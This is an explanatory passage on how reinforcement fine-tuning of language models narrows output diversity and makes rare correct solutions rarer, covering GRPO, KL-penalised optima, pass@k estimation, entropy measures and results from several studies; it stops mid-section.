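# Reinforcement fine-tuning and the loss of rare solution strategies in language models

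## What does reinforcement fine-tuning change in a language model, and how are rare solutions counted?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to fit models to human preferences and to improve them at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

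Reinforcement fine-tuning makes a language model more likely to solve a problem on the first try. It also makes other outputs less likely, including some correct solutions. This loss doesn't show up when models get one attempt per problem, but when they get hundreds, the original model sometimes solves more problems than the fine-tuned one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

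Nearly all the solutions that seem to disappear after reinforcement fine-tuning are still possible, but they become much rarer. A solution that used to appear once in fifty attempts may now appear once in two thousand. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how many attempts anyone is willing to make, so the definitions need some care.

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever text has come so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

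$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from this description, which is useful here because every later stage of training reshapes that distribution. The chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt is the total probability of all its correct answers, so $p$ can be the same whether that probability is concentrated on one answer or spread over a thousand.

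Pretraining raises the probability of each next token in an enormous body of existing text, which produces a model that imitates a very mixed population of writers. Supervised fine-tuning then does the same with a much smaller set of chosen answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes supervised and reinforcement methods with one formula, in which each update moves the log-probability of an answer by an amount proportional to a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In the kind of reinforcement learning discussed here, the model generates the answers, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. An answer that the model never generates during training therefore gets no coefficient.

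In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one a person would choose. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Yue and colleagues' set-up, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) stress in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that a reward of 1 certifies the final answer but not the steps that led to it.

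A reward model gives graded scores, so two acceptable answers rarely score the same, while a checker gives every correct answer the same score, whether it is the textbook solution or a new one.

"Base model" here means the model that reinforcement learning started from, which differs between studies. In the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, it had only been pretrained. In *DeepSeekMath*, it had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) started from a distilled model, meaning one trained on reasoning text from a stronger model.

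### One step of GRPO

Much of the research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO as a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO, an older method, typically trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead estimates this from the average reward of a few sampled answers. The original version of GRPO still scored answers with a trained reward model. DeepSeek later applied the method at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-update rules.

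For one problem, the current model writes a group of $G$ complete answers, or rollouts. The checker gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which yields the rollout's "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The optimiser raises token probabilities in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers them in rollouts with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change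 any token's probability very far in one step.

If all eight answers are correct, the mean is 1, every reward minus the mean is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The same happens if all eight are wrong, because the mean is then 0. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both correct and wrong answers.

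On hard problems, the model usually gets every answer in a group wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates how often this happens in groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 92%, and at 0.2% it is 98%. Larger groups only partly help. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and at a success rate of 1% a group of that size still has no correct answer about 53% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes spending more samples on hard prompts, and points out that discarding uniform groups (all right or all wrong) at a fixed group size shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

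### What the KL penalty would ideally do

Many recipes add a term that holds the model near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two coincide, and it grows as the new distribution puts weight where the old one put little. With $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

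$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

If the optimiser could pick any distribution whatever, exactly one would maximise this:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

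With a right-or-wrong reward, the probability of every correct answer, however rare, rises by the same factor. The probabilities of wrong answers all shrink by another common factor, and the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The proportions among correct answers stay the same as in the base model. In Dymetman's toy case, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As $\beta$ approaches zero, these approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the total probability of wrong answers approaches zero.

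Without the penalty ($\beta=0$), this guidance disappears. A model earns a perfect score whether it always writes the first of the three answers or spreads its probability over all three. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. Even with the penalty, real training only approximates $\pi^*$, because it uses finite samples and can reach only the distributions its network can represent. So when training with a penalised right-or-wrong objective loses rare correct answers, the cause must be how training departs from the ideal, because $\pi^*$ would have kept them.

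### Pass@k

The standard way to look for rare solutions is to sample again and again. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p_x)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k=\operatorname*{average}_{x}\left[\,1-(1-p_x)^k\,\right]$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual estimator for the measure and tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure is an example of coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once within a stated large number of attempts. The paper prints three of the problems in full, with single-attempt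 success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, the model has a 39% chance of solving the last one at least once.

Nobody observes $p$ directly. The obvious approach is to draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and put $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$. That comes out too low on average, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex curve and the sampling errors on either side of the true $p$ do not cancel. For the problem with $p=0.005$ and 200 samples, the plug-in estimate of pass@100 averages about 0.33, when the true value is 0.39. Chen and colleagues use this instead:

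$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all size-$k$ subsets of the $n$ samples that contain no correct answer. Each subset consists of $k$ independent attempts, so it contains no correct answer with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected value of the fraction is therefore also $(1-p)^k$.

The slope of pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and it accounts for most of the measure's odd behaviour. At $k=1$ the slope is 1 everywhere, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on an easy problem and a hard one. At $k=256$ the slope is about 225 at $p=0.0005$, about 1.5 at $p=0.02$, and effectively zero at $p=0.30$. Pass@256 is therefore already close to 1 on any problem the model solves a third of the time, and further improvement on that problem has almost no effect on it. For a given $p$ the slope is steepest near $k=1/p$, so a small change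 in the frequency of a solution that occurs once in 500 attempts affects pass@k most at around $k=500$.

Letting $k$ grow without limit doesn't help distinguish the questions a model can solve from those it can't, because pass@k tends to 1 for any $p$ above zero. Nearly every output has a probability above zero, since the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution at an astronomically large $k$. Wu and colleagues therefore define a question as accessible if the model's success probability on it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In practice, the number of samples sets the threshold, since $n$ attempts will rarely reveal a success whose probability is far below $1/n$. A rare solution is one that has a low probability but can still be found with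 a realistic number of samples, for instance once in several hundred attempts. Failing to see one is weak evidence that it is absent, since even 256 straight failures exclude, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1.2%.

Sampling settings change all these numbers. Temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn, with higher values making them flatter. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some answers have a probability of exactly zero.

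### An example with two problems

Yue and colleagues illustrate their finding with a Problem A that training makes easier and a Problem B that it puts out of reach. To see how the averages behave, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base model solves A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.02, and that training changes these to 0.90 and 0.0005.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
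|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.450 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.504 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.516 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.560 |

On a single attempt, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it at $k=7$, and the trained model barely improves after that, because its chance of solving A is already close to 100% and it solves B only about once in 2,000 attempts. The base model has a 99.4% chance of solving B within 256 attempts, while the trained model would need about 10,300 attempts to match that.

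The trained model can still solve B, but it needs forty times as many samples, so someone who draws only a few hundred will usually not find a solution. A benchmark that reports only first-attempt accuracy would show a large improvement from this training run and would not show the loss on B.

Raising A from 0.30 to 0.90 multiplies its odds of success by 21. Under the KL formula, the ideal optimum with the same $\beta$ would also multiply the odds on B by 21, raising B from 0.02 to 0.30. In the example, B instead falls by a factor of 40. How often real models cross over like this, and at what $k$, is an empirical question.

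### Three kinds of entropy

Pass@k counts solved problems, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has five ways of solving a problem from one that has a single way. To capture that difference, researchers use entropy, $H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one outcome and largest when it is spread evenly. But "outcome" can mean several things, and papers often use the term "entropy" without specifying which.

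Token entropy, which training software commonly logs, is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the positions in an answer. It reflects every small choice of wording as well as the occasional choice between different lines of reasoning.

Answer entropy measures how varied a model's final answers are, regardless of wording. To compute it, researchers sample many responses to a question, group them by final answer, and take the entropy of the group sizes. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) used 256 responses per question for two small Qwen models and found lower answer entropy after RLVR at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model almost never got right. On those questions, the responses were presumably converging on a wrong answer, so when a problem has a single correct answer, low answer entropy is desirable only if the model converges on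 that answer.

Strategy entropy measures how widely a model's correct solutions are spread across different strategies. Yu and colleagues keep only the responses that reach the right answer by valid reasoning, sort them by core solution strategy, and take the entropy of that distribution. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of strategies. If a model uses four strategies equally often, the effective number is 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of correct solutions and the others for 1% each, it drops to about 1.2, although every strategy still occurs. Yu and colleagues likewise define collapse as probability concentrating on far fewer strategies than before, even if none of them reaches zero.

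Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compared DAPO-32B, a model trained with the DAPO recipe, with its base model and found that average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The trained model's individual tokens were less predictable, but its final answers varied less. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports something like the reverse, with token entropy falling during training as the variety of high-level planning phrases increased. A fall in token entropy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is losing strategies.

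A decomposition from Yu and colleagues makes the ambiguity exact. Take the entropy of whole answers, and let $p$ be the probability of success and $h(p)$ the entropy of the bare right-or-wrong outcome. Then

$$H(Y)=h(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{right})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

Total entropy can fall without the loss of any correct solution, either because the model makes fewer errors or because its errors become more alike. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add that wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so high total entropy may mostly reflect varied mistakes. They propose summing $-\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ over correct answers only. This sum also depends on how often the model succeeds, so they measure the variety of strategies separately.

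Counting strategies requires a way to tell when two solutions use the same one. Yu and colleagues group solutions by meaning and audited the groupings against human judgements. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead define a strategy by how answers respond to training. Two answers share a strategy if an update that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates from the remaining answers. To test whether this matches what a person would call a method, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the method in correct MATH-500 solutions from the instruction-tuned model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Pairs with the same label reinforced each other much more strongly than pairs with different labels, which had weak or negative effects on each other. This is decent support for treating the two notions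 as equivalent in competition-style mathematics, although the solutions came from a single model and a language model assigned the labels.

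## Does training on human preferences make a model's outputs less varied?

Worries about lost variety began with RLHF, before RLVR was common. Researchers usually call the effect mode collapse, where a model sampled many times on the same prompt gives a few near-identical answers, the modes (peaks) of its distribution. Post-training, which is everything after pretraining, does cause mode collapse, but how much of the loss comes from the preference stage depends on how much variety the earlier stages left. Most of the evidence concerns variety of text, which is only loosely related to variety of solutions.

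### Early theory and measurements

Korbak and colleagues called the problem distribution collapse. If training only maximises expected reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie for the top score. Ties are rare under RLHF, so this usually means one output per prompt. Neither better exploration nor a better reward model would help, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, any probability on the second-best answer would lower the expected score. They credited the KL penalty with preventing collapse, since the optimal model under that penalty keeps some of the original model's spread.

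Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured what happens in practice. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the supervised model and 16 from the RLHF model, and compared the two sets on three measures:

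- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together
- how often sentences from different outputs contradict or imply each other, according to a language-inference classifier

RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. Kirk and colleagues also took one summary from each post and measured variety across posts, where the gap was much smaller. They read even this small gap as a sign that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The reward model alone doesn't explain the gap, because when they drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, variety across posts was at least as high as the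 supervised model's. OPT models of five sizes showed the same trends. But they saw no meaningful differences in initial experiments on instruction following, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

When Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, performance fell and so did the variety of summaries for a single post. In theory, one would expect variety to increase, because a larger $\beta$ moves the ideal optimum towards the more varied supervised model. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the ideal optimum is evidently a poor guide to what a real training run preserves.

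### Which stage of training loses the variety?

Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with the supervised model it was trained from, so their results don't measure the diversity that supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an early stage-by-stage study, found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level variety and output variety differently.

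Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examine the question in much more detail using Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with public checkpoints from every training stage. The "Think" line was first trained on about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by two teacher models. The "Instruct" line started from the supervised Think model and was trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a broader mix of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then RLVR. A third line, RL-Zero, applied RLVR directly to the pretrained model.

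Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety by the distance between sentence embeddings. The table gives each stage's average effect, in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

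In the Think line, most of the variety was lost before preference training began, and DPO then removed about a tenth of what remained. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of what remained. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's outputs considerably if the model still has variety to lose. The −38 for Instruct is a net change. That line started from the supervised Think model, which had 38% of the original variety, and its broader data raised this to 62%.

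This comparison covers one model family at one size, and the two lines differ in several ways besides the number of teachers, so it can't isolate a cause. A GPT model, not people, judged some of the preference pairs in the Instruct line. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model family. The models' diversity score fell from 22.5% in the pretrained model to 5.3% after DPO, with large drops at both the supervised and the DPO stage.

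The newer results also differ from what Kirk and colleagues found about wording. In the Olmo models, the variety of word sequences stayed stable or rose while the variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, the Think line's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the later models wrote more similar stories in more varied wording.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong concentration

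Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the difference between two rewards equal to the log odds of the preference, here $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds between the two answers become $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. At $\beta=0.05$, the odds are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, and the answer that 40% of raters preferred almost never appears. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed that KL-penalised training amplifies majority preferences in this way, an effect known as preference collapse. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, so the concentration should be less extreme.

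Zhang and colleagues argue that the same amplification acts on a bias that nearly all raters share. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, the reward becomes

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of this typicality bias. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating turns the second term into $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The optimum already contains one factor of $\pi_0(y)$, so

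$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so the base model's probabilities are raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose there are five equally good jokes, with made-up probabilities, and that $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the power is 5.

| Joke | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 63.7% |
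| B | 25% | 25.6% |
| C | 20% | 8.4% |
| D | 15% | 2.0% |
| E | 10% | 0.3% |

The effective number of jokes falls from 4.7 to 2.6. Joke E used to appear once in ten samples and now appears about once in 380, although no rater thought it was worse. Even perfect optimisation would lose variety here because the optimum itself is narrower, unlike with a right-or-wrong reward.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to calculate the probabilities. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative predictability went from one standard deviation below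 average to one above.

This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it regardless of quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more predictable one may be better written.

The size of the effect is also less certain than the formula suggests. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimates of $\alpha$ come from log-probability averaged over tokens. For answers of equal length $n$, a per-token bias gives a power of $1+\alpha/(\beta n)$. With $\alpha=0.57$, $\beta=0.1$ and a twenty-token joke, the power is about 1.3, while putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. The measured bias would therefore sharpen the distribution fairly gently, probably too little to explain a collapse like Tulu's without other causes. It also can't directly explain the loss of variety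 in the Think line, most of which happened before any training on preference data.

### Similar answers from different models

If rater bias and shared training data affect every developer's models in the same way, different models should also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 open-ended prompts from real users, sampling 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models and measuring the similarity of the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, the share was still about 61%.

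The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 25 models produced 1,250 answers when asked for a metaphor about time, and these fell into two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average.

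The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs respond to different prompts, and any two product descriptions of the same phone case will look alike. A few hundred people asked for a metaphor about time would presumably mention rivers quite often too. The main comparison also doesn't follow any model through its training stages, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of overlapping pretraining data or of training on other models' outputs, and Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

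Their work on reward models bears more directly on preferences. They collected 25 human judgements on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating among answers that people rated about equally. Some of this drop is inevitable, because correlations tend to shrink when answers vary less in quality. But a reward model that gives different scores to equally good answers creates small gaps that the exponential then magnifies.

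### When is less variety an improvement?

A pretrained model's outputs vary partly because many of them are bad. If post-training removes the bad ones, variety falls but nothing useful is lost. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models wrote better summaries than their supervised models, and did better on the instructions least like those in training.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the drop in variety comes from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all 16 outputs and again among only the correct ones. Any drop that remains among correct outputs can't be due to the removal of errors. This remainder was 83% of the total drop on instructions with checkable formatting rules, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and under 10% on another (HumanEval). Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the drop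 on HumanEval, but not most of it on formatted instructions.

The tradeoff between quality and variety is clearer in creative writing, which has no correct answers to filter by. A language-model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A post-trained model is therefore the better choice for writing a single story, though it may not be for writing many different ones.

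Variety can be useful even when only one answer is needed. Majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one, works only if the model's errors are spread across different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with a Think model whose reasoning was switched off. Both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

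### Varied text and varied methods

None of these measures counts strategies. Two proofs of a theorem by different methods share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close, while a terse and a long version of the same proof may have embeddings that are further apart. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so their figures describe only the final written answer.

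In programming, the apparent loss of variety depends on how it is measured. Text embeddings showed almost no real narrowing among correct HumanEval solutions, but a comparison of the programs' syntax trees suggested more. The Think model's correct HumanEval solutions had a structural variety of 0.53, compared with 0.89 for the pretrained model's correct solutions. The 0.89 comes from MBPP, however, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

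Restoring varied text doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers, either. To counter mode collapse, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several responses at once, each with an estimated probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Much of the gain seems to come from asking for a list. For jokes, the diversity score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with probabilities added. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the original verbalized-sampling prompt did no better than a plain request for all the answers. With or without probabilities, much of the missing variety was still in the model, and a different prompt brought it out.

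On 300 factual questions, though, the new prompt had little effect. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that at least one of five responses was correct for 43.0% of questions with ordinary prompting and 44.8% with the new prompt. Asking the model to think step by step, which had barely increased diversity in poems and stories, raised the figure to 47.3%.

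## Does training on checkable answers lower success over many attempts?

In most published comparisons, the base model solves as many questions as the RLVR-trained model when both get enough attempts, and it often solves more. This happens even though a checker, unlike a reward model, doesn't rank correct answers against one another, so nothing built into RLVR favours one correct solution over the rest. The loss from training varies a lot. One small model failed after training on about 7% of the questions its base model could solve, while some larger models failed on so few that chance could explain the difference.

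*DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in 2024, but only for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. Yue and colleagues tested for this pattern much more widely, and most later work responds to their results.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, they used SimpleRL-Zoo, a public set of models that other researchers had made by applying GRPO directly to pretrained models. The pretrained models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The training problems came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the reward depended only on the final answer. They also used Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had high scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

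In programming and vision, RLVR is less stable and less effective on purely pretrained models, so CodeR1-Zero (7 billion parameters) and the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from instruction-tuned models, and DeepCoder-14B started from a distilled one. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the vision tests, since a model can get them right by guessing.

Both models in each pair used the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and, in most tests, a limit of 16,384 tokens. The prompts contained no worked examples. Pretrained models usually do better with examples, so leaving them out probably lowered the base models' scores. The number of samples per problem ranged from 128 on the larger mathematics benchmarks to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

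The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the two specialist models initially led by up to nearly 30 points, but their base models still overtook them. Programming and vision tasks showed the same pattern. The programming result is harder to dismiss because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

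After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more Minerva questions nearly every time and fewer at a rate of 10% or 20%. The number of questions it never solved also rose.

### Were the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can solve nearly all the problems that the trained model can.

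They also compared the solutions themselves, since two models can solve the same problem in different ways. They sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems and calculated each response's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token, and it is low when the text is typical of a model's output. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more probable responses. This is decent evidence that RLVR mostly promotes solutions of a familiar kind, but it covers only two problems and isn't evidence about unusual solutions to problems that the base model fails.

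A base model that gets a right answer once in a thousand attempts might have guessed. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Of the hardest questions left, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

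These judgements are open to dispute. One of the two base-model answers that the paper prints in full as correct reaches the right result, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, but a strict marker would not accept the working. CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure, counts an answer only if both the result and the reasoning are correct.

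### Algorithm, training length and other settings

The released models differ in many ways, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using eight rollouts per problem and no KL term. The table gives percentages on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The first GRPO row is from step 150.

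| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
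| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference, and the losses are much smaller than the crossing curves suggest. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the held-out problems, and all six algorithms beat it on MATH500. Yue and colleagues put more weight on the gap between each algorithm's single-attempt score and the base model's pass@256. This gap was at least 40 points on the held-out problems, so no algorithm came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

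Training length mattered more. Between steps 150 and 450 of GRPO, success on the first attempt rose by 3.2 points, while success within 256 attempts fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 of the 821 problems. Wu and colleagues found a similar trend when they applied DAPO to a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 86.7% in the first 30 steps and to 79.7% by step 300. At step 30, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 relative to where it started. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose briefly but ended below its starting level.

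*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that some problems the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but that losses increasingly offset these gains. Some of the gains must be luck, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256, even without training.

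Yue and colleagues tried three changes that one might expect to protect rare solutions:

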